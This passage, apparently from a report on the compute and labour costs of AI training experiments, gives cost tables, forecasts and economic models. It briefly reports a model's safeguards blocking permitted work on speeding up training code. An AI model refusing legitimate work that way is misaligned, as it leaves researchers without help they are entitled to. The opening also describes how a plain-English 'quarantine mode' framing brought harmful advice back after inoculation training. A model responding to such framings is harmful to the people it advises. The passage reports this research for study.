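But inoculation prompting, a much simpler method, did as well or better. Researchers tell the model during fine-tuning that it is an assistant that gives harmful advice, then leave out that instruction afterwards. The new word also failed to contain the behaviour reliably. Telling the model in plain English that the assistant was in "quarantine mode" brought harmful advice back up to 51 percent.

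Each run took about 690 GH200-hours, or roughly $2,100 at $3 an hour. The group midtrained at least 16 versions of the 120-billion-parameter model, for a total of about $33,000 at that price. That is less than one pretraining run cost in *Deep Ignorance*, even though the model is far more capable. The formula would have given only about 30 GPU-hours per run, so it is unreliable for short runs on very large models.

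Training so many versions exposed problems a single comparison would have missed. When the group repeated the main version with newly sampled documents, the rate of harmful advice was 26 percent instead of 21, which gives some idea of how much results vary by chance. Using 10 million tokens of special text had little effect, 300 million worked best, and 1.8 billion raised the rate of harmful advice to 38 percent. The settings that worked for the 120-billion-parameter model did little for one with 30 billion and gave mixed results for one with 550 billion.

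### Studying a finished model can cost as much as training one

Some experiments need no new language model but still use a lot of compute. In 2024, Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind released *Gemma Scope*, a set of more than 400 sparse autoencoders for the company's Gemma 2 models. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to break a model's internal activity into simpler parts, called features, which researchers can often match to concepts such as a place or a grammatical role.

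Lieberum and colleagues report that the project used over 20 percent of GPT-3's training compute, or at least 6 × 10²² FLOP. At 40 percent utilisation, that would cost about $130,000, three times the estimate for talkie's final run. They also saved about 20 pebibytes of the models' internal activity to disk. Storing that for one month would cost $450,000 at an assumed $20 per terabyte per month, so compute may not be the main expense. *Gemma Scope 2*, released in December 2025 for the Gemma 3 models, needed about 110 petabytes of storage.

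Anyone can now download these autoencoders, so most researchers don't have to pay to train them. But each one works only with the model it was trained on, so a group that wanted to see how extra stories about AI had changed a model's internals would have to train its own autoencoders. Studying one layer is affordable, since the average autoencoder in *Gemma Scope* cost about $330 in compute.

### Thousands of retrainings

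The most direct way to measure how one training example affects a model is to train the model again without it. Doing this for each of 50,000 examples would take 50,000 extra runs, and random variation between runs would still hide most of the effects.

In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020), Feldman and Zhang found a method that needs fewer training runs. They trained thousands of image classifiers, each on a random 70 percent of the examples. For any one image, they could compare the models trained on it with the models trained without it. Every run provides evidence about every image, so the number of runs doesn't have to grow with the number of examples.

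Ilyas and colleagues took this much further in *Datamodels* (2022). They trained 300,000 classifiers on random halves of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and used the results to predict a model's output from the list of images it had trained on. At the record low price of early 2018, $0.26 per run, the runs would have cost $78,000. At the current record of about a tenth of a cent, they would cost around $260. Those records are for a different network that contestants tuned heavily for the full dataset, so a real project would cost more but still be cheap.

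In *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021), Zhang and colleagues trained 400 small models, each on a random quarter of a text collection, to find which documents the models had memorised. Training 400 models with 150 million parameters each, on 20 tokens per parameter, would cost about $2,300. With 1 billion parameters and the same ratio of tokens, it would cost $100,000, and with models like those in *Deep Ignorance*, almost $19 million. Researchers can therefore afford the method only on small models, and a document may influence a large model differently.

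### Demonstrations and repeatable methods

The next table gives the estimated cost of each experiment with enough runs to be convincing. Comparisons between versions of a language model use three random seeds per version. Prices are based on $3 per GPU-hour, except for the image classifiers, and exclude preparation, storage and staff.

| Experiment | Cost per run | Runs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
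| Influence of training images (CIFAR-10) | $0.001 | 300,000 | $260 |
| Stories about AI added at the end of training, with a control | $110 | 6 | $660 |
| Influence of documents, 150-million-parameter model | $5.70 | 400 | $2,300 |
| Midtraining a 120-billion-parameter model, with a control | $2,100 | 6 | $12,000 |
| Influence of documents, 1-billion-parameter model | $250 | 400 | $100,000 |
| Autoencoders on the scale of *Gemma Scope* | $330 | 400 | $130,000 |
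| talkie and its modern twin | $43,000 | 6 | $260,000 |
| One subject filtered out, with a control | $47,000 | 6 | $280,000 |
| Four versions with different text about AI | $60,000 | 12 | $720,000 |

The first three are already methods that an ordinary group can repeat and vary, and a well-funded group could do the same with the fourth. The last three remain demonstrations, because a single run uses up most groups' compute budget. Document influence at 1 billion parameters is harder to classify, since each run is cheap but the method needs hundreds of them.

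The runs in the cheap midtraining and late-training experiments all start from the same pretrained model, so repeating them shows how much the last stage varies but not whether the result would hold for a model pretrained with a different seed. Testing that would mean paying for pretraining again.

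## What besides compute prices keeps experiments rare

If compute became ten times cheaper, an experiment like the one in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about a quarter of what it does now, counting the researchers' time. A comparison between two 1-billion-parameter models would cost only about 2 percent less, because the researchers' time already costs far more than the chips. Groups also need a cluster, working code, good data and reliable tests, and cheaper chips don't provide those. AI agents are starting to do some of the work, but they need chips to run their experiments.

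### What academics have to work with

In Khandelwal and colleagues' 2024 survey of academics, four GPUs were typical. Two-thirds of respondents rated their cluster 3 out of 5 or lower, and 41 percent couldn't spread one job across several machines. Only 17 percent said they ran pretraining experiments on models with less than 1 billion parameters. The survey went out by word of mouth, Twitter and Slack, and most respondents were PhD students, so it may not be representative.

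Khandelwal and colleagues estimated training times on such hardware by timing a few training steps on random data and scaling the result up to a full run. They tried nearly 3,000 combinations of model, GPUs and settings. With the best settings, four A100s would take 170 days to train the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, over nine times as long as Pythia-1B would take.

*The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, found a similar level of resources in papers about large general-purpose models from eight conferences between 2022 and 2024. The median paper used four GPUs, and only 13 percent of the papers focused on pretraining. The researchers also surveyed 229 first authors. Where they could compare a paper with its first author's answers, 46 percent of those authors had used more GPUs than their paper stated,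 partly for experiments they left out.

Both surveys cover 2024 or earlier, and universities have probably not caught up since. *Survey of HPC in US Research Institutions* (2025) puts the growth of university clusters at 18 percent a year, compared with 43 percent for national laboratories and 78 percent for industry. At that rate, university clusters would take about 14 years to grow tenfold. Academics who rely on a university cluster benefit from better chips only when the university buys them.

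### Public and donated compute

The main US programme for public AI compute is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR). *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that its pilot supported about 900 research teams and educators in two and a half years. In September 2026 the National Science Foundation awarded $35 million for a centre to run a permanent version. Even if the whole award went to renting H100s at $3 an hour, 900 teams would get about 13,000 GPU-hours each, less than one training run in *Deep Ignorance* used.

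An older programme, ACCESS, gives out time on national supercomputers. It approves small requests quickly but puts large ones through competitive review. Its current funding ends in 2027. Between 2014 and 2023, researchers at the most research-intensive universities used about three-quarters of the computing time on these systems.

A few groups have access to much more compute. Geodesic Research can use Isambard, the British public supercomputer, and one of Khandelwal and colleagues' respondents expected Swiss universities to share 10,000 H100s. AI companies have mostly given other kinds of help. *AI labs can boost external safety research* lists what they offered outside safety researchers in 2024, including about $1,000 in credits from Anthropic for querying its models. These credits help researchers test a finished model but don't pay for pretraining one.

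Free compute also takes time to obtain. According to Allen and Taufer, the share of proposals that the National Science Foundation funds fell from 26 to 19 percent in fiscal year 2025. If every proposal had the same chance, a researcher would now have to write about five on average to win one grant, up from about four. Large calls can also have deadlines too short for a small university to meet. The Department of Energy opened a $293 million programme for AI in science in March 2026, with the first deadline about six weeks later.

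### Engineering, waiting and testing

Skilled engineering can cut the cost of an experiment as much as several years of progress in chips. In Khandelwal and colleagues' tests, models trained 4.3 times as fast with the best settings as with the defaults on the same GPUs. Chip performance per dollar, improving at 49 percent a year, takes 3.7 years to rise that much. Guessing the settings is risky, because the median combination of memory-saving settings took 2.3 times as long as the best. Khandelwal and colleagues' published code finds good settings within a few hours, but someone still has to get the training program working. *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and the Mathematical and Physical Sciences (AI+MPS)* (2025) suggests hiring research software engineers, who work alongside scientists to improve their programs.

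Shared clusters add delays. In Khandelwal and colleagues' survey, one respondent sometimes waited two or three days for GPUs, and another said the waits grew much longer before conference deadlines. An experiment with eight short runs, each planned using the result of the one before, could spend more than two weeks in the queue.

Runs also fail. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models from Ai2, describes a final round of reinforcement learning that took about five days, including at least one lost to technical problems. In another stage, a search for the best learning rate needed about 18 hours of computing but took several days because the cluster was unstable.

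The human work of testing a model can cost more than the GPU time. For *TasteVal*, a test of how well AI models plan experiments, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) recruited 24 human experts for comparison. At an average of $9,123 per attempt, one attempt by each expert comes to about $219,000, while the GPU time for all 20 AI models cost at most $96,000. Few experiments need human experts on that scale, but even multiple-choice tests take work, such as removing the shortcuts that O'Brien and colleagues found in their questions.

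Some experiments need materials that only AI companies have. *Let's have more partial insiders* lists pretraining data, reward models (which score a model's answers during reinforcement learning), training environments and particular checkpoints. However cheap compute becomes, an outside group can't buy these and has to build a substitute or choose another question.

Other useful knowledge is public but hasn't spread. O'Brien is surprised by how often safety researchers fine-tune a model without mixing in some of the text it was already trained on. Their models then lose earlier skills or become incoherent, a problem that people who build models know well.

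### A worked budget: Olmo 3

Ai2 documents its models in unusual detail. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think took 56 days on 1,024 H100s, from the start of training to the final evaluation. *Olmo 3* puts the cost at $2.75 million, assuming $2 per GPU-hour. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) counts everything else that went into the whole family of models. The next table prices those hours at $3 each.

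| Item | GPU-hours | Cost | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining the 32-billion-parameter model | 1.05 million | $3.2 million | 13% |
| All other final runs | 0.44 million | $1.3 million | 5% |
| Development | 6.85 million | $20.5 million | 82% |
| Total | 8.34 million | $25 million | 100% |

Ai2 spent 4.6 hours on development for every hour of final training. The total excludes salaries and another 4.9 million hours on AMD chips, which the team used to generate synthetic training data. Those chips are too different from H100s for the hours to be added together.

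The amount of compute needed for development depends heavily on how new the method is. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026) gives a similar breakdown for Moshi, a speech model. Moshi's language model was its most standard part, and the final run accounted for a much larger share of that part's compute than it did for other parts. Some parts that needed almost no compute for their final training had taken a lot to develop.

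A controlled experiment that reuses Olmo 3's published recipe can skip most of the development work. For SmolLM3, development added 58 percent to the main run, rather than 460 percent. An experiment that needs a new training method, such as training a language model only on text from 1910 or earlier, will probably need an amount of development between those two figures.

### When researchers cost more than chips

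In Hao and colleagues' survey, the median project had four contributors and lasted 123 days. If each person gave it half their working time, together they would put in about 1,400 hours. At an assumed $40 an hour, roughly what a junior researcher might cost a university, their time would cost $56,000. The next table adds this amount to the compute cost of three experiments, each with two versions and three seeds per version.

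| Experiment | Compute | Total with staff | Total if compute were ten times cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining a 1-billion-parameter model | $1,500 | $57,500 | $56,200 |
| Midtraining a 120-billion-parameter model | $12,000 | $68,000 | $57,200 |
| Filtering one subject out of pretraining | $280,000 | $336,000 | $84,000 |

The staff cost is a rough guess, and the filtering experiment would surely need more work than the first. But compute would be the main expense of the first experiment only if that guess were too high by a factor of ten or more. Cheaper chips won't make such small experiments much more common, though they would make a large difference to the filtering experiment.

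*Resource Democratization* presents an older survey of more than 500 AI researchers, who worried more about a lack of talent and data than about a lack of compute, with little difference between academia and industry. But CSET, a Georgetown University think tank that published a fuller account of the survey, reports that heavy users of compute were more concerned about getting enough of it. Researchers who can't afford pretraining may also have stopped planning projects that need it, so a survey about their current work could understate how much compute limits them.

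### How well AI agents run experiments

AI agents could greatly lower labour costs. Karpathy's agents, working on their own, cut the time to train a model as capable as GPT-2 by 11 percent, saving about $5 per run. O'Brien uses agents to launch and monitor long training runs.

Jaffe and Sherburn tested whether AI models can both choose good experiments and carry them out. They wrote eight tasks, such as selecting pretraining data or fine-tuning a model, each with a numerical score. In each attempt, a researcher, either an AI model or one of 24 human experts, described an experiment, and a separate AI agent wrote the code and ran it on one H100. The researcher then studied the result and planned the next experiment, until the attempt had used 40 GPU-hours or 120 hours had passed. The human experts had no AI help with planning. Everyone used the same coding agent, so differences in programming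 skill didn't affect the result.

They compared each model with the best human attempt at the same task:

compute multiplier = GPU-hours the expert needed ÷ GPU-hours the model needed

The two rarely finished with the same score, so the calculation uses the lower of their final scores. If the expert finished with that score after 40 hours and the model passed it after 20, the multiplier is 2.

Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3, with a 95 percent interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide because there were only eight tasks and a model's multiplier could vary greatly between them. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. The quality of their final results has improved more slowly and steadily, doubling every 14.6 months relative to the experts'. So the recent acceleration is in how quickly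 models find a good solution.

These tasks were easier to automate than most research because they always specified the score the model had to improve. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the multiplier for an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop could be due to chance. The models also relied on known ideas. None of the 540 final submissions examined from the models contained a component new to the literature, but neither did any of the human submissions.

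Models' poor handling of random variation is a more worrying weakness for training experiments. The best human experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1, another strong model, rarely repeated an experiment with a new seed. An agent with this habit could easily mistake noise for a real 1-point difference between two pretrained models.

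*TasteVal* doesn't measure whether a model can choose a question worth studying. Anthropic came closer to testing this with 92 pairs of proposals for safety research. The best model's choices matched experienced researchers' preferences 60 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent for human researchers and 50 percent for guessing.

Safeguards on AI models can also hinder experiments. O'Brien found that Claude Fable's restrictions on AI research blocked some attempts to make training code faster, especially the analysis of detailed GPU timing records. He had to use a weaker model for that work.

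### Why cheaper labour can make compute scarcer

An expert's attempt at a *TasteVal* task cost $9,123 on average, and Opus 5.5's cost $282. Both figures include GPU time, which comes to at most $100 at $2.50 an hour. Compute was at most about 1 percent of the cost with a human researcher and 35 percent with an AI one, so the price of compute matters more as labour gets cheaper.

Total demand for compute can also rise. For the price of one expert attempt, a group could pay for 32 attempts by Opus 5.5, which would use up to 1,280 GPU-hours instead of 40. The model's better choice of experiments offsets only part of this increase. Even if each attempt stopped as soon as it matched the expert, at 2.3 times the expert's efficiency, the 32 attempts would use about 560 GPU-hours, 14 times as many as the expert.

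AI agents need chips for their own reasoning as well as for experiments, and SemiAnalysis attributes much of the 2026 rise in chip rental prices to agents. The supply of AI labour is also growing faster than the supply of compute. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the yearly growth at 4.6-fold for AI labour and 2.6-fold for compute. At those rates, if the share of chips used for experiments stayed the same, each of those chips would have to serve about 1.8 times as many agents as a year earlier.

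Academics would compete for those chips with much richer buyers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five leading developers together probably used less than half. The rest is very large, but the leading developers' share has been growing.

### The rebound effect

When something gets cheaper, people often use so much more of it that they save little or even spend more. Economists call this the rebound effect. Suppose demand for compute follows a simple rule, in which k is a constant and ε measures how strongly people respond to the price:

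compute used = k × price^(−ε)

total spending = k × price^(1 − ε)

If ε is above 1, a lower price raises total spending. With ε at 1.5, for example, halving the price makes researchers use 2.8 times as much compute and spend 41 percent more.

Large AI companies' spending suggests that their demand for compute is very strong. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. But revenue and investment were also growing, and compute rental prices rose that year, so the increase doesn't clearly show a response to lower prices.

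The companies also put most of their research compute into work other than final training runs. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took about 10 to 23 percent at the three companies they studied, close to the 18 percent in Olmo 3's budget. Companies evidently find ways to use far more compute than their finished models need. MiniMax and Z.ai do this even though they can learn from larger rivals, and Epoch AI takes this as evidence that copying other companies' ideas doesn't remove the need for experiments. Testing the rebound effect would require tracking these shares as prices change, but the estimates cover only one period for each company.

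When compute gets cheaper, academics seem to do more computing rather than spend less. Hao and colleagues found that the typical number of GPUs per project stayed about the same from 2022 to 2024. If researchers had repeated older work on faster chips, the number should have fallen. Geodesic Research also used its savings to run more experiments, midtraining at least 16 versions of a large model after pretraining only four versions of a smaller one.

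Old experiments still become cheap despite the rebound. A group can run one and spend the savings on extra seeds, which makes the result more reliable. But reviewers may start to expect larger models. Hao and colleagues found that papers using more GPUs were more likely to be accepted and cited, though this may partly reflect the reputation of richer institutions. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) reaches a more reassuring conclusion from papers at leading language-processing conferences.

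### Whether compute or labour limits research

If labour can replace compute, cheap AI researchers could make up for a shortage of chips. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. It is the percentage by which a company raises its compute per worker when wages rise by 1 percent relative to the price of compute. A standard formula that gives both inputs equal weight is:

output = (½ × computeᵖ + ½ × labourᵖ)^(1/p), where p = 1 − 1/σ

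The next table uses it to calculate what happens to research output if labour grows tenfold and compute stays fixed.

| σ | Research output |
|---|---|
| Close to 0 | unchanged |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times as much |
| 1 | 3.2 times as much |
| 2 | 4.3 times as much |

With σ at 0.5, even unlimited labour could only double the output.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ for leading AI companies from changes in the relative price of labour and compute. Their basic model suggests that labour and compute are strong substitutes. Their second model accounts for experiments near the frontier getting bigger, so that the same compute is enough for fewer of them. This model gives a σ of about 0, which means extra researchers would be of almost no use without extra compute.

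The answer therefore depends on whether small experiments can substitute for large ones. If they can, a clever researcher can get far on a modest budget, but otherwise no amount of labour will make a large model cheap to pretrain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls the two estimates inconclusive.

Company budgets suggest that compute and researchers both matter. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion in 2025, including $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.7 billion on compute for serving customers. That left $2.9 billion for staff and everything else. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that salaries made up around a third of the cost of training models. It also argues that if a company spends efficiently, an input's share of spending equals the percentage by which research grows when that input grows by 1 percent. If compute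 made up the other two-thirds, 10 percent more researchers would add about 3 percent to research, and 10 percent more compute would add about 7 percent. This holds only for small changes, and only if companies judge each input's value correctly.

Even very cheap AI labour may be hard to use well. A July 2026 report listed on Epoch AI's page on software progress argues that the difficulty of dividing up work and combining the results could hold back millions of automated researchers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats research as a set of tasks that can't easily replace one another, so progress depends heavily on whichever tasks still need humans.

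The most direct test would be to give research teams random amounts of labour and compute and compare what they achieve. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* proposes this but notes that it would be expensive. Using AI agents as the labour would cost less, and it would be cheaper still to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

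## Estimating when an experiment becomes affordable

If costs keep falling as fast as the price of matching GPT-2 did, a training experiment that costs $1 million today will cost $10,000 in about five years. If only chips improve, the same drop would take more than eleven years. The cost of an experiment that has to keep up with the largest models would never fall that far. Choosing the right rate of decline is difficult, and earlier forecasters often chose badly.

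### The waiting-time formula

If a cost falls by the same factor every year, the wait is:

years to wait = ln(cost today ÷ target budget) ÷ ln(yearly factor by which the cost falls)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. After t years, the cost is today's cost divided by the yearly factor raised to the power t. Setting this equal to the budget and solving for t gives the formula.

The current cost used in the estimate should include the whole experiment. A researcher who enters the price of a single run when the experiment costs ten times as much will underestimate the wait by 2.5 years if costs fall 2.5-fold a year, and by almost six years if they fall 1.49-fold a year.

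The target budget is what the group can spend on compute after paying its staff. Suppose a group has $100,000 for a comparison like the one in *Deep Ignorance*, which needs about $280,000 of compute with three seeds per version. If the cost of compute falls 2.5-fold a year, the compute would fit the whole budget in 1.1 years. But if researchers' time takes $56,000, only $44,000 is left for compute, and the wait is two years. If staff costs alone exceed the budget, cheaper compute will never make the experiment affordable.

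The cost of a run is the number of FLOP it needs multiplied by the price per FLOP. If better chips lower the price 1.49-fold a year and better algorithms cut the FLOP needed 3-fold a year, the cost falls by a yearly factor of 1.49 × 3 ≈ 4.5.

### Worked examples

A drop from $1 million to $10,000 is a 100-fold fall. If the cost falls 2.5-fold a year, that takes ln(100) ÷ ln(2.5), or 4.6 ÷ 0.92, which is about five years. The table also shows how long it would take for the cost of a $43,000 run, roughly the price of talkie's final training run, to fall to $1,000.

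| Yearly change in cost | What it assumes | $1 million to $10,000 | $43,000 to $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls 1.24-fold | Flat rents, better model recipes, same data | 21 years | 17 years |
| Falls 1.49-fold | Chip trend alone | 11.5 years | 9.4 years |
| Falls 1.57-fold | Flat rents, better recipes and data | 10 years | 8.3 years |
| Falls 2.5-fold | The GPT-2 record | 5 years | 4.1 years |
| Falls 4.5-fold | Chip trend and 3-fold algorithmic gains | 3 years | 2.5 years |
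| Rises 3.4-fold | Keeping pace with the frontier | Never | Never |

The smaller run doesn't become affordable much sooner, because its cost must still fall 43-fold. The wait depends on the ratio of cost to budget, not on the cost alone.

When progress is slow, a small difference in the rate can change the wait by years. Raising the yearly factor from 1.2 to 1.3 shortens the first wait from 25 years to under 18, while raising it from 4 to 5 saves less than six months. Careful measurement of the rate is therefore most useful to a group that expects slow progress.

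For an experiment that keeps pace with the frontier, the formula gives about −3.8 years. The same share of frontier compute would have cost $10,000 nearly four years ago, if the same trends held then. A group planning such an experiment should run it now or choose a question that a smaller model can answer.

### Why GPT-2 got cheaper more slowly than published rates imply

The 4.5-fold annual rate is the product of two widely quoted estimates, 1.49-fold for chips and about 3-fold for algorithms. At that rate, the training price would have fallen from $43,000 to about $1.20 over the seven years between GPT-2 and the nanochat model that matched it, but it actually fell to $73.

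The projection overestimates the fall in the cost of matching GPT-2 almost entirely because it overestimates algorithmic progress. At 1.49-fold a year, the price of a FLOP would have fallen 16-fold over seven years, which is within the actual range of 13- to 27-fold. A 3-fold yearly reduction in the FLOP needed would have compounded to almost 2,200-fold, but the nanochat run used only 22 to 44 times less compute than GPT-2.

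One explanation is that GPT-2 is a small model by current standards, and Gundlach and colleagues found that the biggest algorithmic gains grow with compute. Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, uses a thought experiment to show how this inflates the published rates. In it, developers switch to Transformers in 2018 and then only build bigger ones until 2025, and the Transformer's advantage grows tenfold with the increase in size. A statistical study would record a tenfold algorithmic gain over those seven years, about 39 percent a year, although nobody had invented anything after 2018. GPT-2 was already a Transformer, and matching it doesn't require a bigger model, so this effect couldn't have lowered its price.

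The published rates also measure different things, even when they seem to confirm one another. Byrnes lists three estimates: the halving of compute needs every eight months that Ho and colleagues found, a 3-fold yearly fall in the price of running models, and a guess of about 4-fold a year by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The 3-fold figure isn't about training. The 4-fold figure, if it had held for the seven years or so that Amodei has worked on Transformers, would mean a 16,000-fold gain from algorithms, which Byrnes finds absurd. Amodei also mentions his team's 2020 estimate of 1.68-fold a year, which is almost exactly how fast the compute needed to match GPT-2 fell.

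The choice of test can't explain the gap, because it probably made the measured saving look larger, not smaller.

Double counting may inflate some estimates too. When a company adds chips, its engineers have to work just to keep utilisation from falling, and Byrnes suspects that Amodei's figure counts this work as algorithmic progress. Such double counting can't explain the estimate by Ho and colleagues, because they counted FLOP rather than GPU-hours.

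Scale is probably the main reason. In controlled runs on small models, Patel and Han found that the compute needed fell 1.57-fold a year. Multiplying that by the chip trend gives a 2.3-fold annual fall in cost, close to GPT-2's 2.5-fold. The GPT-2 record therefore looks normal for a small model trained from scratch, and the 3-fold algorithmic rate is the wrong rate for such experiments.

Even 2.5-fold is slightly optimistic as a forecast. Raising utilisation to 50 percent contributed a factor of 2 to 4 to GPT-2's total saving, and there is little room for another gain of that size. Without it, the price would have fallen 2.0- to 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, the $1 million experiment would take about six years to reach $10,000.

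A group free to choose its methods and data could reasonably assume a rate of 2- to 2.5-fold, provided rents follow chip prices. If it has to keep its original data, only better model recipes help, and the rate drops to 1.49 × 1.24, or 1.85-fold, which makes the wait 7.5 years. An exact repeat gets cheaper only as chips and utilisation improve. The 4.5-fold rate makes sense mainly for experiments that can start from somebody else's finished model or learn from its outputs.

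### How earlier forecasts turned out

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, published a report on when somebody could afford to train AI capable of transforming the world economy. It uses the same inputs as the waiting-time formula, namely the compute required, its price, the available budget and the rate of algorithmic progress. Cotra revised some of the numbers in 2022.

The same year, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with similar questions. The 169 participants included 80 superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting events. Hadshar compares their forecasts with Cotra's in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*. Only 31 or 32 superforecasters answered each question about compute, and those questions didn't match Cotra's exactly.

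| Forecast | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020: FLOP per dollar in 2025 | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 6 × 10¹⁷ for H100 renters |
| Cotra, 2022: FLOP per dollar in 2025 | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ | 9 × 10¹⁷ for renters, about 3.4 × 10¹⁸ for buyers of new chips |
| Cotra, 2020: compute for the largest run by 2025 | $1 billion | About $700 million |
| Superforecasters, 2022: the same by the end of 2024 | $35 million | At least $40 million by 2023 |
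| Cotra, 2020: time for compute needs to halve | 2 to 3.5 years | 8 months across the field, 1.5 years in small controlled runs |
| Superforecasters, 2022: the same for image classifiers | 1.6 years | Open until 2030; about 9 months in earlier data |

#### The price of compute

Cotra's first price forecast was fairly close to actual rental prices. It started from about 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar in 2020 and assumed that the price would halve every 2.5 years. In November 2025, an H100 rented for $1.96 an hour and, at the one-third utilisation Cotra assumed, delivered 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, 1.5 times the forecast. A year later, higher rents had reduced this to 3.9 × 10¹⁷, while the forecast had risen to 5.3 × 10¹⁷, so it was now too optimistic.

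The 2022 revision raised the 2025 figure almost tenfold. Hadshar recounts that Cotra based the new estimate on a newer chip that was two to three times as powerful, assumed that large companies paid a third to a half of the public rental price, and raised the assumed utilisation from a third to a half. For an ordinary renter, the new figure was four times too high even at 50 percent utilisation.

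Compute was much cheaper for the companies Cotra had in mind. A company that bought GB200s at $44,000 to $49,000 per chip and ran them non-stop for four years at 50 percent utilisation would get about 3.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, before paying for electricity, cooling and the building. The cost of compute depends heavily on who is buying, so a forecast made for a frontier company can mislead a university.

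The superforecasters predicted 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar for 2024, at retail prices. By 2023, Epoch AI's estimate was outside their 90 percent interval. Some had used outdated prices and unknowingly predicted that future chips would be worse value than those already on sale. The superforecasters also expected the price of compute to halve only every 4.1 years until 2050, but since 2023 the compute that a dollar of chips buys has doubled every 1.7 years.

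#### The largest training run

Cotra's original guess of a $1 billion training run by 2025 was close. The compute for xAI's Grok 4, released that year, would have cost about $700 million at November 2025 rents and 40 percent utilisation. In 2022, after technology shares fell, Cotra said that such a run seemed a little less likely, which made the forecast slightly worse.

The superforecasters' forecast of $35 million was already too low when OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, less than five months after the tournament closed. Many of them had multiplied the current cost by a modest factor, while Cotra had worked backwards from what large companies could afford.

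#### Algorithmic progress

The most consequential mistake was underestimating how fast algorithms would improve. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares Cotra's estimate of about 30 percent a year with a measured rate of 200 percent. Cotra started from Hernandez and Brown's study of image classifiers, then assumed slower progress because researchers can improve a narrow, well-defined benchmark more easily than a general ability. Astral Codex Ten argues that progress is actually faster on hard tasks, and that matching an old image classifier is an easy task for which researchers had already found most of the improvements.

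How far off Cotra's estimate was depends on what one wants to forecast. In the small controlled runs by Patel and Han, better model recipes alone halved compute needs every 3.2 years, which is within Cotra's range. Including better data shortened the halving time to 1.5 years, so Cotra was still too pessimistic, but much less so than the comparison with the whole field suggests.

An error in the assumed rate compounds, so it can move the estimated date by many years. In 2023 Tom Davidson extended Cotra's model and got a median date of 2043 for human-level AI. According to Astral Codex Ten, John Crox later replaced the growth rates with Epoch AI's measurements, and the date moved to 2030. Cotra had said that algorithmic progress was the least researched part of the model, and Marius Hobbhahn criticised the model for using single values where it should have used ranges. If the cost falls by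 a factor of anywhere from 1.24 to 4.5 each year, the $1 million experiment becomes affordable in 3 to 21 years, and that range reflects the uncertainty better than any single date.

#### Markets and simple trends

Forecasts from rental markets have been no more accurate. Silicon Data's forward curve was off by 84 percent after a year. *Tracking the AI trade in prediction markets and perpetuals* (Armani, 2026) reports a more recent forecast from the prediction market Polymarket. On 17 August 2026, the B200 rented for $6.17 an hour on Ornn's index, and traders saw a 65 percent chance that the price would end the year below $6. By late November the price was around $9, so it would have to fall by about a third in a month to reach $6.

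Extending a trend by hand is a respectable alternative. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that, on the 38 tournament questions with known answers, individual forecasters, including superforecasters, failed to beat a simple program that extended the current trend. The median of all their forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's but didn't beat the program either. This is partly because many questions were about things that, unlike GPU rents, change slowly.

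Superforecasters also underestimated AI progress. On four questions about AI benchmarks and competitions, they gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, while experts in the field gave them 24.6 percent.

### What could break the trend

If rents suddenly halve and then follow the old trend, the wait shortens by ln(2) ÷ ln(yearly factor) years, which is nine months at a yearly factor of 2.5 and 1.7 years at 1.49. If rents suddenly double, the wait lengthens by the same amount.

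#### A glut of chips

Rents would fall quickly if companies built more data centres than their customers needed. Armani compares the risk to the fibre-optic boom of the late 1990s, which ended when the price of network capacity collapsed and ruined the companies that had borrowed to build it. Goldman Sachs estimates that AI investment will reach nearly $1 trillion in 2026. Very large data centres take about two years to build, according to Epoch AI, so capacity ordered during a shortage can arrive after demand has weakened.

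A glut of compute would help academic groups at first, but it would also discourage companies from building more capacity. In August, Polymarket traders saw only a 5 percent chance that the B200's rental price would end 2026 below $3.50 an hour.

#### Lasting scarcity

Prices could also stay high for years. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that demand for AI chips still exceeded supply and that Anthropic had spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in a single quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. J.P. Morgan expects the price of ordinary computer memory to have risen more than 400 percent between the start of 2024 and the end of 2026.

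If rents stayed flat, better methods would be the only source of savings, and the cost of the $1 million experiment would take 10 to 21 years to fall to $10,000. Hourly rents can fluctuate by as much as 137 percent over a year, according to the research firm Allium (cited in Fortune, 2026). A rise of that size would add about 11 months to the wait if the cost otherwise fell 2.5-fold a year.

#### A new architecture

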